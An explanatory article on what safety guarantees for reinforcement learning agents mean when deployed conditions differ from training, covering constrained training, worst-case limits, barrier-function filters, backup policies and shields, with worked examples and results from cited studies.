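# What counts as a safety guarantee for a reinforcement learning agent facing unexpected inputs

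## What a safety guarantee is, and why unexpected inputs strain it

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. Researchers have applied RL to dexterous robot hands, stratospheric balloon navigation and blood glucose control. A safety guarantee for an RL agent is a claim that, under stated assumptions, harm will not occur or will stay below a stated rate. The agent usually learns in a simulator and then works in a world that can differ from it, where it may encounter unexpected inputs. These are observations, responses of the environment or sequences of events unlike those in its training. Whether the guarantee still holds for such inputs depends on the kind of guarantee.

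### The agent, its environment and its policy

RL researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it with five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At each time step, the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment then moves to a new state. "Markov" means the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

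The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, the average total of discounted rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \dots\big]$$

This formula accounts for harm only if somebody writes it into the reward. For example, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target. The reward was −1 for every time step in which the box was not at the target and 0 once it was there. Dropping the box on the way lowered the agent's total reward only through the delay.

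The process also assumes that the agent can see the whole state, which it often cannot. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the hidden state of the world from the agent's observation, and notes that researchers often treat the two as the same for simplicity. This causes few problems when the hidden quantities never change, because the agent can infer them through interaction. The arm in the experiment received 25 numbers describing the gripper, the box and the goal. These did not include the box's weight, but the omission did not matter as long as every box weighed the same.

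An agent begins training with more or less random actions and improves from there, which is one reason to train it in simulation, where a crash does no physical damage. Haider and colleagues trained their arm for three million steps. Once rewards and safety reach an acceptable level, developers typically freeze the policy's parameters, so that it no longer learns, and deploy the agent on the real task.

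A frozen policy returns an action for every input. The arm's policy maps any 25 numbers to 4 numbers that move the gripper, even when the 25 are readings that no simulated arm ever generated. Nothing in the output marks it as a guess. Haider and colleagues call this failing silently, and point out that deep neural networks are especially prone to confident outputs on inputs far from their training data.

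The agent's own actions also shape what it observes next. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph will see the same next photograph regardless. For an agent, the probability of a whole run of states and actions is a product in which the policy and the environment alternate:

$$p(s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots) = \mu_0(s_0)\,\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here μ₀ is the distribution of starting states. A small change in the transition rule P shifts the next state, the policy responds to that shifted state, and its response shifts the state after that. A small difference between the simulator and the world can fade if the policy happens to correct it, or grow until the agent is in a state it never reached in training.

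### Safety and trustworthiness

Safety engineers commonly define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk of harm, so a system can count as safe even though it could still cause harm. Haider and colleagues adopt this definition, in which risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a harm of size 10 is then the same risk as a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harm of size 1,000. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk more loosely as a "combination" of probability and severity, which leaves room to weigh a rare catastrophe more heavily than multiplication would.

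Calling a risk "unreasonable" requires a comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) treats the risk from a fully automated vehicle as unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The first global rules for driverless systems, adopted in June 2026, likewise call for makers to show "no unreasonable risk" and require driving at least as good as a competent human's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Someone also has to choose the comparison for a robot arm or an insulin pump, and that choice partly determines what counts as safe.

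The same EU regulation distinguishes "functional safety", which concerns hazards from components that malfunction, from "operational safety", which concerns hazards that arise while everything works as built, such as when the system misses an object, fog or low sun disturbs it, or a person makes a foreseeable mistake. Unexpected inputs are mostly an operational safety problem. The sensors work and the network computes the function that training produced, but that function is wrong for the situation.

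Trustworthiness requires more than safety. An agent may be safe by luck, meaning that it would never cause harm but nobody has good grounds to believe so. A trustworthy agent behaves predictably and has known limits, and other people can check the evidence for both. Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, divide trustworthiness into robustness, generalizability, safety and transparency, where transparency includes whether the system can be audited. Under their framework, developers answer a list of questions and must support each answer with evidence.

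Three practitioners tried it on their own projects with small drones and ground vehicles. One question was whether the system can detect that the agent has left the conditions it knows. One practitioner named a specific statistical distance between incoming observations and the training data. Another admitted to having no complete answer and assumed that some anomaly detection would already be on board. Only the first answer gives an outsider something to check.

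### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee has a claim, assumptions, a confidence level and a scope. People tend to quote only the claim, but unexpected inputs usually break one of the other parts.

In the robot arm example, Haider and colleagues counted an episode as safety-critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. In 100 test episodes under the training conditions, the arm delivered the box 99 times and never had a critical drop. A standard calculation turns that record into a guarantee. If the true rate of critical drops were above about 3%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 episodes. So the claim is "critical drops in at most 3% of episodes", and the confidence level is 95%.

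These two percentages measure different things. The 3% is about the arm, and the 95% is about how far the test can be relied on. Guarantees of this form go by the name "probably approximately correct", and *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) adapts the name to safety. In symbols,

$$\Pr\big(\text{violation rate} \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

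where ε is the tolerated rate, here 0.03, and δ is the chance that the test sample was misleading, here 0.05. More testing tightens the bound. With 300 clean episodes in place of 100, ε would fall to about 1%.

The scope is the range of conditions the claim covers. For an automated vehicle, this is the operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as the area, weather, time of day and type of road. The assumptions are what must be true within that scope for the reasoning to be valid. For the arm, the main assumption is that future episodes come from the same process as the test episodes, with the same box, friction and spread of starting positions.

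Haider and colleagues then made the box twenty times heavier, and the frozen policy produced critical drops in 30 of 100 episodes. With a box that slid along the table at constant speed, it produced them in 68. The calculation behind the 3% was correct, but one of its assumptions no longer held, and three million clean episodes with the old box would not have helped. If the guarantee's scope was "boxes on this table", the heavy box fell within that scope but violated the assumptions. This is the worst kind of input because the operator still believes that the guarantee applies. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues of methods from control theory and RL, gives the general rule that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement.

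### Three levels of safety

Brunke and colleagues also sort safety claims by strength. They describe each safety requirement with a constraint function c(s, a, w) of the state s, the action a and the random disturbance w. The requirement is met when c is at or below zero. For a car, c might be the required gap to the vehicle ahead minus the actual gap.

Safety level I only encourages the agent to respect the constraint. A designer can tolerate some violation and add a penalty for it to the objective, or can limit the expected total over a whole run of N steps:

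$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c(s_t, a_t, w_t)\right] \le d$$

If the cost c is, say, 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, the limit d constrains only the average number of violations per episode. When d allows one violation per hundred episodes, an agent can comply by having one violation in every hundredth episode, or by having 9,999 clean episodes and one that contains a hundred violations.

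Level II demands that the constraint hold with at least a stated probability p:

$$\Pr\big(c(s_t, a_t, w_t) \le 0\big) \ge p \quad \text{for every time step } t$$

The limit applies to each time step separately. If p is 0.999 and violations at different steps are independent, the chance of completing a 1,000-step episode without a violation is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In practice violations tend to cluster, so the true chance may be much higher, but the formula does not guarantee this.

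Level III requires that the constraint hold at every step, without exception:

$$c(s_t, a_t, w_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } t$$

Kushwaha and colleagues give examples of limits that must hold at every step: the torque in a robot's joint, where exceeding the maximum once can ruin the hardware; the distance between a car and an obstacle; and the altitude band of a drone. One system can combine different levels of guarantee. In their sketch of a treatment planner, the drug dose has a hard ceiling at every step, while the risk of death has a probabilistic bound.

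According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard limits suit cases in which a single violation is catastrophic, while soft limits suit exploration in simulation, constraints that are only preferences, and violations from which the system can recover. The review adds that hard limits require an accurate model of the system and a willingness to accept cautious behaviour.

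The levels rank the strength of claims without measuring how fragile their assumptions are, and unexpected inputs can break those assumptions. In control theory, a level III proof typically covers every disturbance up to a bound that the engineer fixed in advance. If a gust exceeds that bound, the proof no longer guarantees anything. A level I policy trained on a wide range of gusts might handle that gust better, though without a guarantee. A "hard" guarantee is therefore hard only while its assumptions hold, and an agent with a level III certificate can be less safe in an unfamiliar environment than one with no certificate. Haider and colleagues found that most RL methods offered only level I, that stronger guarantees were available only for systems with few dimensions, and that researchers tested almost exclusively in the training environment.

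### Why an input is unfamiliar, and whether it matters

Haider and colleagues separate three causes of unfamiliar inputs, each of which calls for a different remedy. One is that the world has changed since training or never matched the simulator, as with the heavy box. Another example of this cause is a patient whose body differs from the simulated ones. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses diabetes management to study whether safety guarantees from training carry over to such conditions.

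Alternatively, the world is the same but training never explored the region. An agent learns mostly about the states its own behaviour leads to, so it can miss large parts of the environment, as well as very rare events. Or training did cover the region, but the policy learned it badly because training stopped too early, the network was too small, or later training overwrote what the policy had learned earlier.

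More and better training in the same simulator can expose gaps in exploration and learning before deployment, but not a change that the simulator does not contain. Haider and colleagues therefore class the changed world as an "unknown unknown" and the other two causes as known ones. Bad learning also makes a guarantee difficult because the policy may respond poorly to an input that looks ordinary and is close to thousands of training examples. Comparing that input with the training data would not reveal the problem, whichever of the disputed definitions of "unlike training" one uses.

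Neither the novelty of a situation nor success at the task reliably shows whether harm occurred. When Haider and colleagues placed the box near the edges of the table, outside its usual starting positions, the arm still delivered it in 89 of 100 episodes, and 88 episodes had no critical drop. With the heavy box, the arm completed the task in 82 of 100 episodes, but 30 episodes had a critical drop, so at least 12 of those 30 counted as successes.

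Familiar situations can be dangerous too. In the usual setup, the agent may explore unsafely in the simulator, so its training data include crashes and the moments just before them. A car speeding toward a barrier may therefore be in a state that appeared many times in training.

### Five views of a guarantee

Researchers and engineers differ over where a guarantee should come from, and five views are common. Much of safe RL treats the guarantee as a constraint that the policy learns to respect while it learns the task. Control theorists try to prove that no event allowed by a mathematical model of the system and a bound on the disturbances leads to harm. Engineers who favour runtime assurance pair an unproven policy with a trusted monitor, which switches to a simpler fallback controller when the policy's actions become dangerous. Researchers who work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection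 tie safety to recognising unfamiliar situations, where the data do not come from the process that produced the training data, and raising an alarm in time. Practitioners of safety assurance, the discipline behind the industry's safety standards, look for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

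## Safety as a constraint learned in training

To build safety into training, the designer adds a second signal, called the cost, and sets a limit on it. The cost measures harm, just as the reward measures success. Training then searches for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the cost within the limit.

Learning safety as a constraint requires no equations for the system the agent controls, only experience that includes a reward and a cost after each step. In the diabetes simulator of *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent does not observe a patient's insulin sensitivity. It receives 14 numbers, including glucose readings and meal history, and learns from what follows its recommendations. The approach also works with networks of any size, because the cost changes only what the network learns from. Methods that come with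 proofs have more trouble with complex systems. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) say that earlier provably safe methods struggle or become impractical with even ten state variables.

A limit also lets the designer trade performance against harm openly. Some trade is unavoidable, since a car that never moves is safe but useless. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained a simulated car to reach goals, with separate limits on three kinds of harm. With all three limits set to zero, its average return was about −0.3 and its total measured harm was 4.3. With each limit set to 15, the same agent reached a return of 14.2 with measured harm of 12.5, without retraining.

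### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d to the ordinary decision process. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Because the limit applies to an expectation, it belongs to the weakest of the three safety levels.

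Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under such a limit may have to act partly at random, since a mixture of behaviours can reach the limit exactly. Suppose the limit is 0.01 crashes per episode, and an agent can either drive fast and crash in half of its episodes or drive slowly and never crash. If it picks 2% of episodes at random to drive fast, it averages exactly 0.01 crashes per episode. If fast driving earns more reward, this agent earns more than one that always drives slowly.

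### The Lagrangian method

The commonest way to train under a limit is to charge the agent for cost at a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and let the price adjust itself. The agent then learns from a penalised reward:

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

Training repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average cost, Ĵ_c.
2. Improve the policy on the penalised reward with an ordinary RL algorithm.
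3. Adjust the price by a step size α times the amount by which the cost missed the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is 25 units of harm per episode, the step size is 0.01 and the penalty weight starts at zero. If the first batch averages 65 units per episode, the weight rises by 0.4. If the next averages 45, the weight rises by another 0.2, to 0.6. If the penalty is now large enough to change the agent's behaviour and harm drops to 15, the weight falls to 0.5, which lets the agent take slightly more risk. Ideally the weight settles where harm just meets the limit. The designer only has to choose the limit, which has a plain meaning, and training finds the weight.

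In practice, the penalty weight often fails to settle, because it responds to harm that has already happened and the policy takes time to respond to it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the penalty is too weak for a while and then overshoots, so the policy alternates between violations and excessive caution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the weight's update to integral control, which reacts only to accumulated error. One remedy adds terms for the current error and its rate of change, as an industrial controller does. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further and estimates the disturbances acting on the safety cost, though its tests were all in simulation. Developers freeze the policy before deployment, and if they do so while the penalty weight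 is too low, the deployed policy may exceed the safety limit.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies the cost limit at each update instead of slowly adjusting a penalty on cost. Before each update, the algorithm uses data from the current policy to predict how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the largest predicted gain in reward among those whose predicted cost stays within the limit. These predictions are reliable only near the current policy, so a "trust region" limits how far each update can move the policy. If the policy already exceeds the cost limit, the update lowers cost even if that also lowers reward.

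In theory this controls the cost throughout training, but the algorithm estimates the cost from samples and replaces the true constraint with a straight-line approximation, so an update can still violate the constraint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits CPO with "near-constraint satisfaction" and describes the Lagrangian version of PPO, a popular RL algorithm, as simple and easy to add.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

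Both methods usually limit average cost. A designer who worries about rare disasters can instead limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. With a limit of 25 on the worst 5%, the five highest-cost episodes in a hundred may average no more than 25, however low the costs of the other 95 are.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires use a related limit on how far episodes exceed a budget b. They require the expected value of max(C − b, 0) to be close to zero, where C is an episode's total cost. Episodes under budget then cannot offset episodes over it. They compared this limit with ordinary ones in a simulated task where a car drives to goals among hazards, with a budget of 25. They trained each method five times and tested each run on 1,000 episodes.

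| Agent | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Lagrangian, limit on the mean | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Agent also observes its remaining budget, limit on the mean | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Agent also observes its remaining budget, limit on the excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The standard agent met its constraint, with a mean of 19.2 against a limit of 25, but exceeded that limit in more than a quarter of its episodes. The last two rows differ only in the kind of limit. Changing it nearly eliminated the overruns but reduced the return by about 18%.

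### Violations in the training environment

Yun and colleagues tested harder requirements. In one task, a simple simulated vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 metres to either side of a lane's centre while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre, so accurate tracking and safety conflicted by design. In the other, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop whose top lay above a 3-metre ceiling. They trained ten agents per method, ran each for 1,000 episodes, and counted an episode as safe only if it had no violations.

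A Lagrangian agent was safe in 30.0% of the lane episodes and 58.6% of the quadrotor episodes, while a CPO agent was safe in 64.2% and 70.0%. These results show how much harm can remain when a limit on expected cost is the only protection. The agents may still have met their training limits, because requiring each episode to be safe is stricter than limiting expected cost.

Training with a heavy fixed penalty, rather than one adjusted during training, did much better, with 100% safe episodes in the lane task and 99.9% with the quadrotor. In the lane task the resulting agent was overcautious, with a typical sideways tracking error of 1.11 metres against 0.52 for the Lagrangian agent. With the quadrotor it was safer and more accurate than the Lagrangian agent. So training alone can produce very safe behaviour. But a lighter penalty left only 1.8% of lane episodes safe, and a designer cannot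 know in advance how heavy the penalty needs to be.

Results are better on smaller problems. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested CPO and the Lagrangian version of PPO on grid mazes, a Pac-Man game and a data-streaming task, where the permitted chance of reaching an unsafe state ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Both methods seemed to learn the constraint correctly, but neither optimised the reward in every task.

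### The fog example

In all of these experiments, the test conditions matched the training conditions. The central objection to learned constraints is that they measure safety in the training environment.

Suppose a driving policy crashes in every foggy episode and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then simply the share of episodes with fog. If 1% of training episodes are foggy, the rate is

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.01$$

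and the policy meets a limit of 0.01 crashes per episode. The developers then deploy it in a valley where 30% of episodes are foggy, and it crashes at a rate of 0.30, thirty times the limit. The policy has not changed. The constraint held only for the training mix.

Training did not push the policy to fix the problem, either. Once the measured number of crashes reaches the limit, the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for each crash, stops rising. If slowing down in fog loses reward, a policy that slows down scores worse than one that has all its permitted crashes on foggy days.

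More generally, if no kind of episode is more than K times as common in deployment as in training, the deployment cost is at most K times the training cost. Here K is 30, which gives the 0.30. CVaR protects against this kind of change because the average cost over the worst 1/K of training episodes equals the highest average cost that could result from making some episodes up to K times more common. If the limit of 0.01 applies to the worst thirtieth of training episodes, the policy can crash in at most one foggy episode in thirty. Its crash rate in the valley would then be at most 0.30 × 1/30 = 0.01, as required.

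This protection requires the overall crash rate in training to fall to 1 in 3,000, and checking a rate that low takes many thousands of episodes. Training must also include some fog. If it doesn't, K is infinite, and even the strictest limit on crashes in training gives no guarantee about crashes in fog.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* trained eight constrained algorithms, including CPO and Lagrangian methods, to recommend insulin doses and meals. Each policy learned on one simulated patient and then treated nine others in the same age group with the same type of diabetes. The safety targets were blood glucose within the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5.

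Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on average for the training patients, but all seven missed both for the new patients. The eighth had already failed on the training patients. CPO's time in range fell from 87.3% to 76.7%, and its risk index rose from 4.1 to 5.7. For the Lagrangian version of PPO, time in range fell from 85.3% to 75.2%, and the risk index rose from 4.1 to 6.2. Performance fell far less than in the fog example, but still enough to miss the targets.

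### Randomised and worst-case training

An obvious reply is that one patient per group is a poor training set. If an agent trains on many patients, or in many kinds of weather, more of what it meets later will be familiar. Domain randomisation does this by drawing the simulator's properties, such as friction or mass, at random. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, write the constrained version as

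$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\, J_\xi(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mu}\, C_\xi(\pi) \le d$$

where ξ is one setting of the simulator, μ is the distribution that the designer draws settings from, and J and C are the reward and cost in that setting.

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) trained agents to adjust computing capacity to demand, using randomly varying traffic, and then tested them on other traffic patterns. The PPO agent had no service violations under constant, periodic or steadily rising loads, but did worse under sudden bursts. The SAC agent coped better with changing loads but still had 8.1 violations on bursty traffic, and it used more computing resources throughout. A well-tuned fixed rule beat many of the learned agents when conditions changed because it had no training distribution to overfit.

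Randomisation alone does not solve the fog problem, because the limit is still an average. The training set with 1% fog was already a randomised one. Worst-case training, also known as robust training, removes the dependence on proportions by requiring the policy to meet the limit in every environment in a chosen set U:

$$\max_{\xi \in U} C_\xi(\pi) \le d$$

If U contains a foggy environment, a policy that always crashes there fails, however rare fog may be. As and colleagues explain that training a policy to meet this standard is hard at scale because the environment that is worst for cost may differ from the one that is worst for reward, and because practitioners usually have to alter their training systems considerably. U must also be chosen carefully, since if it includes fog so thick that no driver could see the road, the only acceptable policy may be to stay parked. Ordinary randomisation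 has a milder form of this problem. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) notes that overly broad ranges can add unsolvable or uninformative scenarios and degrade performance, and that good ranges differ from one problem to the next.

Then there is the gap between every simulator and the world. As and colleagues prove a bound on the real cost:

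$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_\xi\, C_\xi(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_\xi(s,a)\big]$$

D is the distance between the simulator's predicted next state and the real one, averaged over the states and actions that the policy produces in simulation. L measures how sharply future cost changes with the state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fraction γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even a small error per step can allow a large cost that the simulation doesn't show.

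Computing D requires data from the real system, so SPiDR uses a substitute. It runs several randomised simulators from the same state and penalises any action whose outcome differs between them. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations in which the simulators are unreliable. On two real robots, the trained policies stayed within their limits without prior real-world training, while policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation often exceeded them.

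This is probably the best answer to the objection for errors that the simulators can represent, such as uncertain friction. The formal guarantee assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the real mismatch, and disagreement between simulators is a good substitute for that mismatch mainly when the real environment is close to the simulated ones. Disagreement doesn't reveal anything that all the simulators leave out. If none of them models fog, their predictions about a foggy road will agree but be wrong, and the penalty will be close to zero where the agent needs it.

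Curcio and colleagues instead use training to determine the range of conditions the policy covers. They start with a small set of starting states that a simplified model shows to be safe, train a policy there, and test it on freshly sampled scenarios. They add every failure to the training set. When the policy passes, they enlarge the region and repeat. The final regions were about 6 times as large as mathematically certified ones for balancing a pole on a cart, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The user receives a policy and a statement of where it passed, which is more than most constrained training provides. The statement is still only "probably approximately correct", and it covers only scenarios drawn from the distribution used in testing.

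This condition still applies when the agent keeps learning after deployment. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) trains on a family of tasks and proves that every policy the agent tries while adapting to a new task meets the safety limit. The proof assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. A foggy valley would satisfy that assumption only if the training distribution could have produced one.

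## Safety as a proof from a model

Control theorists tend to reserve "guarantee" for a mathematical result that covers every trajectory (the whole sequence of states in a run) the system is permitted to follow. On this view, a thousand clean test episodes don't prove that the next one will be safe. Yun and colleagues object to Lagrangian methods and CPO because the policies may do well in tests, but catastrophic failures can still occur after deployment. They add that a formal guarantee is generally impossible without prior knowledge of how the system behaves. A proof therefore starts from a model, a set of equations that determine how the state changes under each action.

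*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* gives the usual definition. A system is safe if no trajectory that begins in a permitted starting state ever enters an unsafe state. Under this definition, a rare situation counts as much as a common one, provided that the model contains it.

### Invariant sets

Take a vehicle that is driving straight at a wall. Its state consists of the gap z to the wall and its speed v, and its brakes can slow it by up to b metres per second every second. A collision occurs when z falls below zero, but a positive gap is not enough for safety. One metre from the wall at 10 m/s, the vehicle has not crashed yet and no action can save it. The distance it needs to stop is

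$$\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 10 m/s, with b equal to 5 m/s², that is 10 m.

The states in which z is at least v²/2b form an invariant set, meaning that some permitted action, here full braking, always keeps the vehicle inside it. As the vehicle brakes, the gap and the remaining stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so a vehicle that starts braking with 2 m to spare stops 2 m from the wall.

Engineers can use an invariant set to prove safety for runs of any length with a short argument. They show that the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that from each state in the set, some action keeps the system in the set. By induction, a controller that always chooses such an action never reaches an unsafe state.

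### Control barrier functions and the safety filter

A control barrier function h(x) measures how far inside the invariant set the state x lies. It is positive inside the set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. For the vehicle, h = z − v²/2b, the distance to spare. If the system changes over time according to f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action, then the action must satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

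- f(x) is the change that happens whatever the agent does. The vehicle's gap shrinks at rate v.
- g(x)u is the change that the action causes. Here u is the acceleration, which is negative when the vehicle brakes.
- ∇h(x), the gradient, gives the effect on h of a small change in each state variable. Multiplied by the bracket, it gives the rate at which the safety margin grows or shrinks.
- α(h(x)) is the fastest rate at which the margin may shrink. The function α increases with h and is zero at h = 0, so the agent may approach the boundary quickly from far away but may not cross it.

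With α(h) equal to h per second, the inequality for the moving vehicle becomes

$$-v - \frac{v}{b}\,u + h \ge 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad u \le -b + \frac{b\,h}{v}$$

At 10 m/s on a dry road, a gap of 30 m gives h = 20 and allows any acceleration up to 5 m/s². A gap of 12 m gives h = 2, and the vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or harder. With a gap of 10 m, it must brake fully.

A safety filter applies this inequality to the learned policy. At each step it takes the action π(x) that the policy proposes and finds the nearest permitted one:

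$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - \pi(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the inequality and the actuator limits}$$

If the policy proposes coasting at a gap of 12 m, the filter changes the action to braking at 4 m/s². If the policy proposes full braking, the filter leaves the action unchanged. The inequality is linear in u, so the calculation takes little compute. The filtered policies of Yun and colleagues took less than a millisecond per decision.

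Choosing h well is difficult. If the engineer had used the plain gap z, the action would not have appeared in the inequality, because braking affects the gap only through the speed. The filter could then have had no action that satisfied the condition. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists filters without a feasible action among the open problems of barrier methods, together with deadlock, in which the agent stays safe but stops making progress.

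### Backup policies and PS2-RL

For the vehicle, school physics gives a formula for the invariant set. No such formula is known for a drone in the middle of a flip, and standard numerical methods compute the set on a grid of states. With 200 points per variable, the grid has 8 million points for three variables and about 10²³ for ten.

PS2-RL, the method Yun and colleagues propose, avoids the grid. It relies on a backup policy, which has the same role as full braking in the vehicle example.

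1. The engineer certifies a small base set around a steady condition, such as driving straight at constant speed, in which a simple linear controller provably keeps the system.
2. RL trains a backup policy to reach the base set quickly without passing through unsafe states. The policy earns βᴺ for a safe arrival after N steps, with β below 1, and nothing otherwise.
3. During operation, the computer simulates the backup policy from the current state over a fixed horizon T. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in the base set, the current state belongs to the invariant set.
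4. A filter adjusts the task policy's action so that such a path remains available. The task policy trains with this filter in place.

In symbols, with S the safe states, B the base set and Φ(x, t) the state that the backup policy reaches from x after time t, the invariant set is

$$C_T = \{x : \Phi(x,t) \in S \ \text{for all } t \le T, \ \text{and}\ \Phi(x,T) \in B\}$$

The learned backup policy does not need its own certificate, because the computer checks each path before relying on it. A poor backup policy shrinks C_T and makes the agent more cautious, but not unsafe.

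Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on the lane and quadrotor tasks in which Lagrangian and CPO agents had frequently violated the safety constraints. The lane task has three state variables and the quadrotor task has ten.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
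| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Filter with an explicit barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

Much of the gain came from the learned backup. It could recover from 84% of the quadrotor states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed backup, and the difference was largest near the ceiling that the drone had to stay below. This is good evidence against what had been a standard complaint about provable methods, that a proof of safety greatly reduces performance.

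The safety comes from the filter. When Yun and colleagues removed it from the trained quadrotor policy, no episode was safe. The policy had learned to fly with the filter correcting it. A filter added only after training also gave 100% safety, but tracking was 41–45% worse.

The theorem assumes known, deterministic dynamics, and all the tests ran in simulation under those dynamics. The 100% result therefore confirms that the mathematics and the code work, but it is no evidence of how the method would perform on a drone whose dynamics have changed because its motors have aged.

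### Shields from logical rules

Shields apply the same idea to rules in formal logic. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced them to RL in 2018. An engineer writes the safety requirement as a formula about sequences of events, such as "never enter the junction while the signal is red". An algorithm then uses a model to find which actions would make a violation unavoidable, and the shield blocks those actions during training and use.

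Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train at position x that must stop before a point e. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses between braking at rate B and accelerating at rate A. It may accelerate only if

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B} \le e$$

The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for a full control cycle, and the last is its stopping distance from the higher speed. With v = 10 m/s, A = 1 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 1 s, the train needs 22.6 m of free track to accelerate, although it could stop within 10 m if it braked at once. The extra 12.6 m is needed because the controller, once it has chosen to accelerate, cannot brake until the next cycle, one second later.

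Engineers can use a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of an argument, to prove that the train never passes e, however many control cycles run. Software then turns the rule into a monitor for any learned controller. If the controller commands acceleration when the inequality is false, the train brakes instead.

### Probabilistic shields

Sometimes no action is perfectly safe, and a shield that insists on certainty would have nothing to permit. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead limit the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to a chosen value p. They first compute β(s), the lowest such probability that any policy could achieve from state s. It equals 1 for unsafe states and otherwise satisfies

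$$\beta(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\beta(s')$$

The usual way to solve this equation starts from zero and works upward, so it underestimates the risk if it stops early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use algorithms that produce an upper bound instead.

The agent then carries a risk budget, which starts at p. With each action, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state. Each of these budgets must be at least β for that state, and their probability-weighted average must not exceed the current budget.

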